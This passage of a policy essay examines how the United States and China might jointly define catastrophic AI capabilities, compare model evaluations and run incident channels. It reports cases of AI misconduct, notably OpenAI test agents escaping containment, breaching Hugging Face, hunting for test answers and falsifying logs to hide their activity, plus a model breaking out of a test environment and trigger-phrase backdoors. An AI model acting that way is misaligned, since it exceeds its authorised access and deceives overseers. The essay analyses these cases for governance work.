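| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, not public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |

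V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but much worse on the other three, two of which use questions that developers can't freely download.

To combine the results, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A model's chance of success on a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

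DeepSeek's figures may look better for several reasons. Its model may have been trained on public benchmark questions or close copies of them. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results. But CAISI also chose the five subjects and weighted them equally, and a different mix would have produced a different gap.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, but its estimate covers only cyber skills, so it does not necessarily conflict with CAISI's figure of eight months. The cyber gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matches that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, while its cyber ability matches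 that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The two institutes therefore largely agree on GLM-5.2's cyber skills. An overall score would have made the model look less dangerous than it was in cyber, the area that matters most to a cyberattack threshold.

UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 included ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That test therefore didn't depend on either government's secret material. The institutes also published 95% intervals with the scores, and a bilateral test should do the same.

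DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to CAISI's findings on V4 Pro. A Chinese official could fairly object that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. The official could also object that CAISI's 2025 report covered the models' censorship and growing popularity as well as their security. That scope makes it easier to dismiss the evaluations as part of a commercial contest. These objections don't show that the scores are wrong, but they are a good reason for any joint report to cover only dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

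### Chinese tests of American and Chinese models

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most detailed Chinese testing. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers thirteen models, eight Chinese and five American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It updates the tests for cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not the biological and chemical tests from 2025.

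The researchers separated helping a person carry out a cyberattack from a model attacking alone, much as an American drafter might. They measured the first with hacking puzzles from CyBench, a public benchmark, and the second with their own benchmark, which they expanded to 32 simulated environments. Models quickly solved CyBench puzzles of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes.

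Those results are already old, since they cover no model released after January 2026. No humans took part, so the puzzles measure only indirectly how much a model would help a person. The report is still useful to a negotiator because it shows that a state-backed Chinese laboratory can test American and Chinese models for the same dangers and publish its methods.

Other Chinese institutions test for these dangers too. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from fifteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that companies' own assessments are not standardised or independently verified, and that one-off outside tests can't show how risks change. Regular testing like the platform's would suit a bilateral agreement because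 it would show whether a model was approaching a threshold. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, presents a separate benchmark for frontier risks.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has said Shanghai AI Laboratory's results were similar to his company's. This is encouraging, especially from a company that favours tight controls on China. But it is one person's impression, and the two sides could reach similar conclusions about which models are worrying and still disagree about whether a given model crosses a threshold.

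### What allied institutes learned by testing together

The international network of AI safety institutes has run several joint exercises without China. In the first, in late 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was convenient because anyone could download it. The tests used software from Britain and Singapore. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that safeguards worked better in some than in others. An American team working in English and a Chinese team working in Chinese could therefore report different refusal rates without either making a mistake. Both teams should test in both languages and use the more worrying result.

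The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, which required the company's cooperation and considerable trust between the two governments. The American and Chinese governments trust each other much less. They could start with the Llama exercise, in which nobody had to reveal a secret model.

### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of working with a rival. The work could advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper rates shared protocols and research on verification as less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

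That ranking is awkward for anyone who wants a joint definition, because evaluations are what a threshold needs. But the risk depends on what the two sides exchange. Four arrangements would let them compare results while keeping some things secret:

| Arrangement | What could leak | What both sides gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share methods but not questions | Which dangers each side tests for most | Results in a comparable form | Feasible now |
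| Test the same public models in parallel | How skilled each side's testers are | A measure of how far their results differ | Feasible now |
| Use a neutral third party | Questions and perhaps models, to the host | One result that neither side produced | Proposal; no host exists |
| Seal the questions inside a secure computer | The score, and anything that escapes through a flaw | A test in which neither side sees the other's secrets | Early demonstrations |

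**Sharing methods** means agreeing on the kinds of task, the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing protocols carries little risk because protocols mostly record what both sides already know, though governments may try to shape a standard to suit their own companies. Singer would also let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, but not reveal how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or what specialist biological knowledge they supply during tests.

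Elicitation is therefore both a large source of disagreement and one of the hardest things to share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a technique for getting the most out of a model in a test can also make the model more useful to a rival. Testing the same public models in parallel lets the two teams compare results without explaining their best techniques. If the American team gets 60 successes out of 100 on a public model and the Chinese team gets 40, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They can look for the cause in their settings, or at least allow for the difference when they compare later results.

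Parallel tests have a good precedent in nuclear arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the size of an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect two years later. Two governments could share an open-weight model far more easily than access to a nuclear test site. They might begin with one American and one Chinese model and a harmless task, such as attacking a small simulated network that both sides agree to publish.

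Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI told Khaleej Times that technical and governance researchers, who can compare evaluations, are more likely to make progress than governments negotiating binding standards. A pilot of this kind would suit those researchers. It would also make Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices more concrete. Neither government has yet reported carrying out that plan.

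**A neutral third party** could run one test for both countries. Singapore might be acceptable, since it has led joint exercises and Concordia AI has an office there. But the host would see both sides' questions, and their models too if it ran them itself, so intelligence agencies would want to break into its systems. That risk might be tolerable for cyber tests that testers replace often, but neither government is likely to hand over its best questions on biological weapons.

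**Sealed tests** would avoid the need to trust a host. One side would load the questions into a protected computer and the other would load the model. The computer would run the test and release only the score. The owner of the questions could first publish a short digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone later changed a word. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit known for software that analyses data without revealing it.

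A sealed test between rivals would be much harder. Each side would have to believe that the computer had no backdoor, and American companies design many of the most suitable chips. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. This would help more with the software than with the chips. A company could also submit a weaker model than the one it sells.

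### Checking models that anyone can download

Each government can already check the other country's open-weight models without asking permission, as CAISI did with V4 Pro. It can use its own secret questions, remove the safeguards itself, and repeat the test as often as it likes. A bilateral agreement could start with these models immediately.

However, one round of tests isn't enough. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, later training, design, tools or release method. They also note that existing safeguards usually fail against at least some of the ways users can alter an open model, so estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain than for a closed model.

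Published weights don't reveal everything either, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code only when it sees a particular phrase. The committee is not neutral, since its report argues for an American alternative to Chinese models, but the same technical problem applies equally to American weights.

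This kind of checking would also be lopsided, because Chinese companies publish most of their strong models while the best American ones are closed. American testers could examine nearly everything Zhipu sells, but Chinese testers couldn't do the same with OpenAI's models. Chinese officials would have reason to ask for something in return.

### Checking closed models

Evaluators can test a closed model through its public service, which is presumably how Shanghai AI Laboratory tested GPT-5.2 and Claude. But safeguards stay on in the public service, so a low score may only mean that the model refused. The thresholds drafted earlier apply with safeguards off, so testing a closed model against them requires the developer's help.

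Each government could ask its own companies for that help and tell the other side whether a model had reached a threshold. British and American institutes already test models before release, and Chinese developers have begun to give outsiders early access. Zhipu, for instance, gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before widening access and publishing the weights. Both governments could make such reports now, but each would have to take the other's on trust.

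Bucknall and colleagues discuss methods that would let outsiders verify an audit's reported results without seeing everything the auditor saw. These methods are still at the research stage for models of this size. Until they work, the two governments could exchange full descriptions of their tests, including the number of attempts, even if they withheld the questions. If a description listed five attempts with a small budget, the other government would at least know that a pass meant very little.

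### Looking for models that nobody has announced

Neither government can test a model it doesn't know about. The most promising way to find one is to monitor the computing power that training requires. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations, the limit in the three American state laws, would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. That many chips are hard to hide because they fill a large building and draw a great deal of electricity.

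A training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would need only about 1,000 chips for the same period, which could easily escape notice in an ordinary data centre. Computing power also shows only that someone may be training a large model. Inspectors would still have to test the model to find out whether it could, for example, forecast the weather or hack computers. Monitoring would be more useful for deciding where to ask questions than for deciding which models are dangerous.

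Proposals include devices that record how chips are used, inspections of data centres, and spot checks on chip shipments. All of them would have to withstand physical tampering, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the technology as being at an early stage. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security while counting its chips. The two sides could compromise by approving in advance exactly what an instrument can record, much as the Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

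Even that is far from what the two governments have discussed in public. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips may contain tracking or tampering devices, and American companies would strongly resist Chinese inspectors. For now, each government would have to rely on satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and spies to find an undisclosed model, and it probably wouldn't tell the other how it found one.

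## Applying a draft definition to real cases

The definition below combines the thresholds already sketched for biology and cyberattack with a clause on loss of control. It is an illustration, and nobody has agreed to it. Square brackets mark disputed wording, as in diplomatic drafts.

> A model has a catastrophic capability if tests that both governments accept cannot rule out that, with its safeguards off, it could: (a) at least double the chance that people without specialist training could make a biological weapon able to kill more than 50 people, compared with the tools available in 2021; or (b) disable a professionally defended power, water, hospital or payment system without human help. [(c) A model also has one if it has broken into a computer system that its operator had not authorised it to enter.] Before releasing such a model, its developer must inform its own government and add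 safeguards against misuse. The developer must not publish the weights. This text does not restrict a government's own use of a model.

Neither government has commented on a text like this, so the arguments attributed to them here are inferences from their other statements and interests.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that separated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal their activity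 by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching the company's datasets for answers to the test they were taking. Nobody had told them to attack the company. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The definition covers the research model only if clause (c) is kept, and the result depends on the word "authorised". OpenAI had authorised the models to attack test targets, but Hugging Face was not one of them. The models' lack of malice makes no difference. The word "authorised" also avoids a problem with the loss-of-control threshold sketched earlier, which applied to a model doing "an ordinary task". A developer could have argued that a hacking test isn't an ordinary task.

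Without clause (c), the breach does little to show whether the model meets the definition. Hugging Face isn't a power, water, hospital or payment system, so breaking into it doesn't show that the model could meet clause (b).

American officials would probably call the breach a testing accident that one American company caused, another suffered, and both disclosed. They might want clause (c) deleted, because the best-known case under it is American. Chinese officials would have an incentive to keep it for the same reason. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked in a post whether the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models, according to the Center for American Progress. But Beijing might also hesitate, because the clause could cover a Chinese model. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*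 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Moonshot would therefore have a large stake in whether breaking out of a test counts as breaking into a system.

The case also shows a fault in the draft. The developer's duties begin "before releasing" a model, but this model did its damage before any release. A better text would also require developers to contain a model during testing.

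### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as presenting public information as a secret it had uncovered.

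The definition doesn't cover this campaign because of the word "disable". The hackers were after information, and Anthropic did not report that they had shut down any essential service. The human involvement matters less, since clause (b) depends on what a model could do alone in a test. Claude would almost certainly not have met that condition either, because Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, failed all ten attempts to take over the British institute's undefended network.

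Washington would want the definition to cover a foreign state's AI-assisted break-in at a government agency. Replacing "disable" with "break into" would also describe what American intelligence agencies do to foreign networks, and the draft would still exempt government operations. Beijing would deny involvement and ask for proof. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account. Chinese officials could add that the model was American and that its safeguards had failed.

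Anthropic noticed the campaign because the hackers were using its service. With an open-weight model, they could have worked on their own computers, where no AI company would see them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne describes capable Chinese open-weight models as "running well beyond anyone's oversight".

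### An open-weight Chinese model over the cyber threshold

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model that disabled a simulated water system defended by a professional security team in 3 of 30 attempts. The company plans to publish the model's weights next month.

No such model is publicly known, and the evidence on how close Chinese developers are is mixed. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American cyber assessment in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In November the testing company Vals found a much smaller gap on two simulated corporate networks, where a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and a restricted OpenAI model 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost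 $2–3 with the DeepSeek model and $17–46 with GPT-6-Sol. The July and November tests differ too much to show that the gap is closing, and neither result shows that a model could defeat a professional security team.

The definition covers the imagined model, so the dispute would instead be about what the company must do with it, and about the word "publish". Washington would want the weights kept inside the company. Beijing might agree to stop publication for its own reasons. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. They quote Charles Li, an analyst at the cyber research company TeamT5, who thinks Beijing increasingly sees such capabilities as strategic assets.

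An export ban would keep the weights from foreigners, but the company could still give them privately to Chinese customers or a security agency. The draft would allow that too, because a private transfer isn't publication. It might therefore keep the model from criminals but leave it with the hackers American officials fear most. Those officials could ask for the draft to say "transfer" instead of "publish", but the exemption for governments would still let a Chinese agency use the model. Washington would also have to accept limits on similar arrangements at home, such as OpenAI's practice of giving selected partners access to restricted models.

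Chinese officials could also accuse the United States of a double standard. The Center for American Progress says the US government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models exempts Chinese open-weight models. The United States would therefore be asking China to stop a release that the US framework does not cover.

The company might avoid the dispute by making the model less dangerous. Moonshot says it reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). If testers tried hard to restore those abilities and failed, the model would be below the threshold and the company could publish the weights.

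### A model rated CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as CB-1 but not CB-2. This roughly means that the models may help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but couldn't replace leading specialists working on new ones.

Clause (a) probably covers both models because it uses the words "rule out". Anthropic first adopted its CB-1 safeguards as a precaution. If the draft instead required tests to "show" a doubling, neither model would qualify on the public evidence.

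American negotiators could accept "rule out" with little effect on Anthropic, which already keeps its weights private and has added safeguards. They might still resist it because the Trump administration dislikes precautionary rules. Chinese negotiators would have more reason to prefer "show", because "rule out" could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights even when nobody had demonstrated any danger.

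Biology may still be where agreement is most likely. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the dialogue and reported the results in ChinaTalk. Chemical, biological and similar threats, along with biosecurity controls on models, ranked near the top for value and feasibility combined. But the seven former officials in the group rated only nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software above 50% for feasibility. Kimmel drew this small sample largely from his professional contacts, so the results only hint at diplomats' opinions.

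### Dangerous models and dangerous events

No one is publicly known to have made a biological weapon with either Claude model, so there would be nothing to report about them through an incident channel, even if Anthropic's worries are justified. A capability threshold is meant to make developers act before anyone is harmed.

The security company CrowdStrike says hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, but no published test shows a DeepSeek model crossing the threshold in clause (b).

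A model may not need any hacking ability to cause a crisis. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* relays a report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese vessel and wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear materials. American aircraft were reportedly on their way to intercept the ship when someone caught the mistake. The account is second-hand, so the details may be wrong. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry has been too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger. Testing the chatbot for biological or cyberattack capabilities would not have revealed this danger, which came from people acting on a wrong answer.

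The two governments therefore need a separate definition of an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes defining one as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems and want other mechanisms to handle clearly hostile acts attributed to a state.

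The experts interviewed by VOA suggest other triggers. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and would want both countries' leaders involved quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

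The table applies these ideas to three of the events above and to a breach in Australia. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

| Event | Elmgren and Koh | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only if the response was "large-scale" | Yes | Probably not | Yes, a research accident |
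| Australian Medicare service | Probably not | No, it happened in a third country | No | Yes, a research accident |
| GTG-1002 | No, once someone attributes it to a state | Unclear, since people directed the model | Not on the published facts | Yes, a deliberate attack |
| Mistaken report on the ship | Perhaps, since lives were at risk | No | Only if the interception had caused harm | Neither category fits |

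Triolo's trigger is the easiest to apply quickly, because officials can often establish that an agent has entered a system before they know how much harm it did. But it would also require a warning about an agent that entered a shop's website and left. The two governments could combine the three suggestions into graded levels. They could exchange regular lists of minor intrusions, send an immediate warning when an incident crosses the border or causes serious harm, and alert the leaders in Sisson's gravest cases.

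Excluding attacks by states is difficult in practice because attribution takes time. In the first hours of a campaign like GTG-1002, investigators may not know whether the attackers work for a government. If Washington asked Beijing about the campaign through the channel, it could alert the hackers.

### What companies must tell their own governments

A government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's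 request, but their analysis covered only 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore knows about the earlier warnings mainly from OpenAI.

The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigation had turned up, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

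If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of American-made agents attacking it, and for a week nobody at OpenAI could have explained why. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask whether the agents came from the other country, and let the other government volunteer a warning. To answer, each government would need the power to get quick replies from its own country's laboratories.

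Existing rules don't clearly provide this. California's SB 53 generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified logs might meet that description, though OpenAI could dispute it. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Those deadlines are much shorter than California's, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network, so the developer of the model that did the damage might not have to report anything.

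It is also unclear whom the companies should tell. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some relevant role and finds that no single institution clearly controls model evaluation or release decisions. It describes a parallel problem in China. Elmgren and Koh suggest a channel between the State Department and CAISI on the American side and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side, so that each pair combines diplomats with people who understand the models. They would open the channel before domestic reporting is ready, because waiting could take too long. That is sensible as long as nobody takes a lack of messages to mean that nothing has happened.

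### From notice to delayed release

The easiest response is for one government to notify the other. After an incident, it would say which systems were affected, whether the activity was continuing, and whether any state agency had ordered it. Notice that a model had crossed a capability threshold would be more sensitive, so in that case the draft requires developers to inform only their own government.

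The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, often serve as a model for such notices. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as operating around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of certain ballistic missile launches, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. Staff don't have to debate whether a missile launch has occurred, but an AI centre could work as smoothly only if officials had agreed beforehand on what counts as an incident.

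Consultation requires more openness. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials start the September talks with a technical briefing on Hugging Face and let the Chinese side ask questions. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET, who thinks an effective way to influence China is "just to honestly show what we're observing". A briefing could reveal weaknesses in an American laboratory's security, so officials would have to wait until the laboratory had fixed them.

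Added safeguards would address the Hugging Face problem. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the system-level guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's judgement of its own tools, but it suggests correcting the draft so that "safeguards off" means only switching off a model's refusals. Testers need to do that to see what the model can do, but they can keep monitoring its behaviour.

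Delaying a release is the most expensive response, and it would not have helped in either of the real incidents. OpenAI's research model was never released, and Claude was already on sale when GTG-1002 used it. Delay is most useful for the imagined open-weight model, because publication can't be undone. The other government could also easily check whether the weights had been published, though not whether the company had shared them secretly. A delay should end when a set condition is met, such as the model passing a repeat test after the developer has removed the capability. Otherwise the developer would face an indefinite ban and have a strong reason to dispute the first test.

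### What the rival proposals would do

In a separate IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, regularly exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set up procedures for incident notices, and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials and company representatives. Godek and Elmgren model the proposal on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on safety at sea.

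The maritime agreement didn't prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft from colliding in 2001, but the two sides held a special meeting under it later that year. China cancelled meetings under the agreement in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in 2024. The arrangement has lasted through crises but has been much less useful for managing them. A similar AI dialogue could probably produce definitions and review incidents afterwards, but officials shouldn't count on it during the first hours of an attack.

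The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to set up an "AI red phone" and also to define a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to slow frontier development. The phrase comes from the CCTV post, which called for distinguishing such threats from "what is merely technological competition". The definition could start narrow and expand later.

American officials could accept that phrase without appearing to impose their own idea, but it works poorly for the four cases. Washington would call GTG-1002 a genuine threat, and Beijing could call the accusation part of the technological competition. They could have the same argument with the sides reversed if American officials tried to stop a popular Chinese open-weight model. "Genuine" invites each government to judge the other's motives, and negotiators would still have to write something like clauses (a) and (b) to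 define it.

Brookings would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating commitments. The exchange wouldn't settle any of the four cases, but it could help officials learn which disputed words matter before they try to negotiate them. Elmgren and Koh's notices would also be voluntary. Of these plans, only the Center for American Progress's would make crossing a threshold a reason to slow development, so it needs the most precise definition.

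### Hotlines that nobody answered

China has often left American crisis calls unanswered. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list the main cases:

- After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
- After the collision of the two aircraft in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador.
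- During Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither the US defense secretary nor the country's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart.
- In 2023 China refused the defense secretary's call about the balloon the United States had shot down.

The main success came in autumn 2020, when General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link to reassure Chinese officials who feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Unofficial Track 2 contacts had passed on these concerns beforehand. Beijing wanted the call because of this fear, whereas in most of the other cases Washington was trying to calm a dispute in which China saw itself as the injured side.

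Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders think hotlines encourage American risk-taking, as a seatbelt might embolden a speeding driver. Officials below the top leadership can't easily speak for the government and could be accused of foreign influence if they tried, so they may wait days for their leaders to decide how to respond. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain leverage.

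These reasons suggest that China would be most likely to use an AI channel when an American model had entered a Chinese system and Beijing wanted to know whether the intrusion was an attack. It would be less likely to answer if Washington called to complain about a Chinese model. A channel that worked only in the first case would still be worth having, because an accidental intrusion mistaken for an attack could start a military crisis.

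Some of the problems have practical remedies. Elmgren and Koh say the defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which would make it useless in a fast cyberattack. They want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and use it regularly for ordinary exchanges, so that a message in a crisis isn't the first in months. Freeman and McFarland favour a text link, an idea they take from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl. A junior official could acknowledge a written warning without replying, so the sender would at least know that someone in Beijing had read it.
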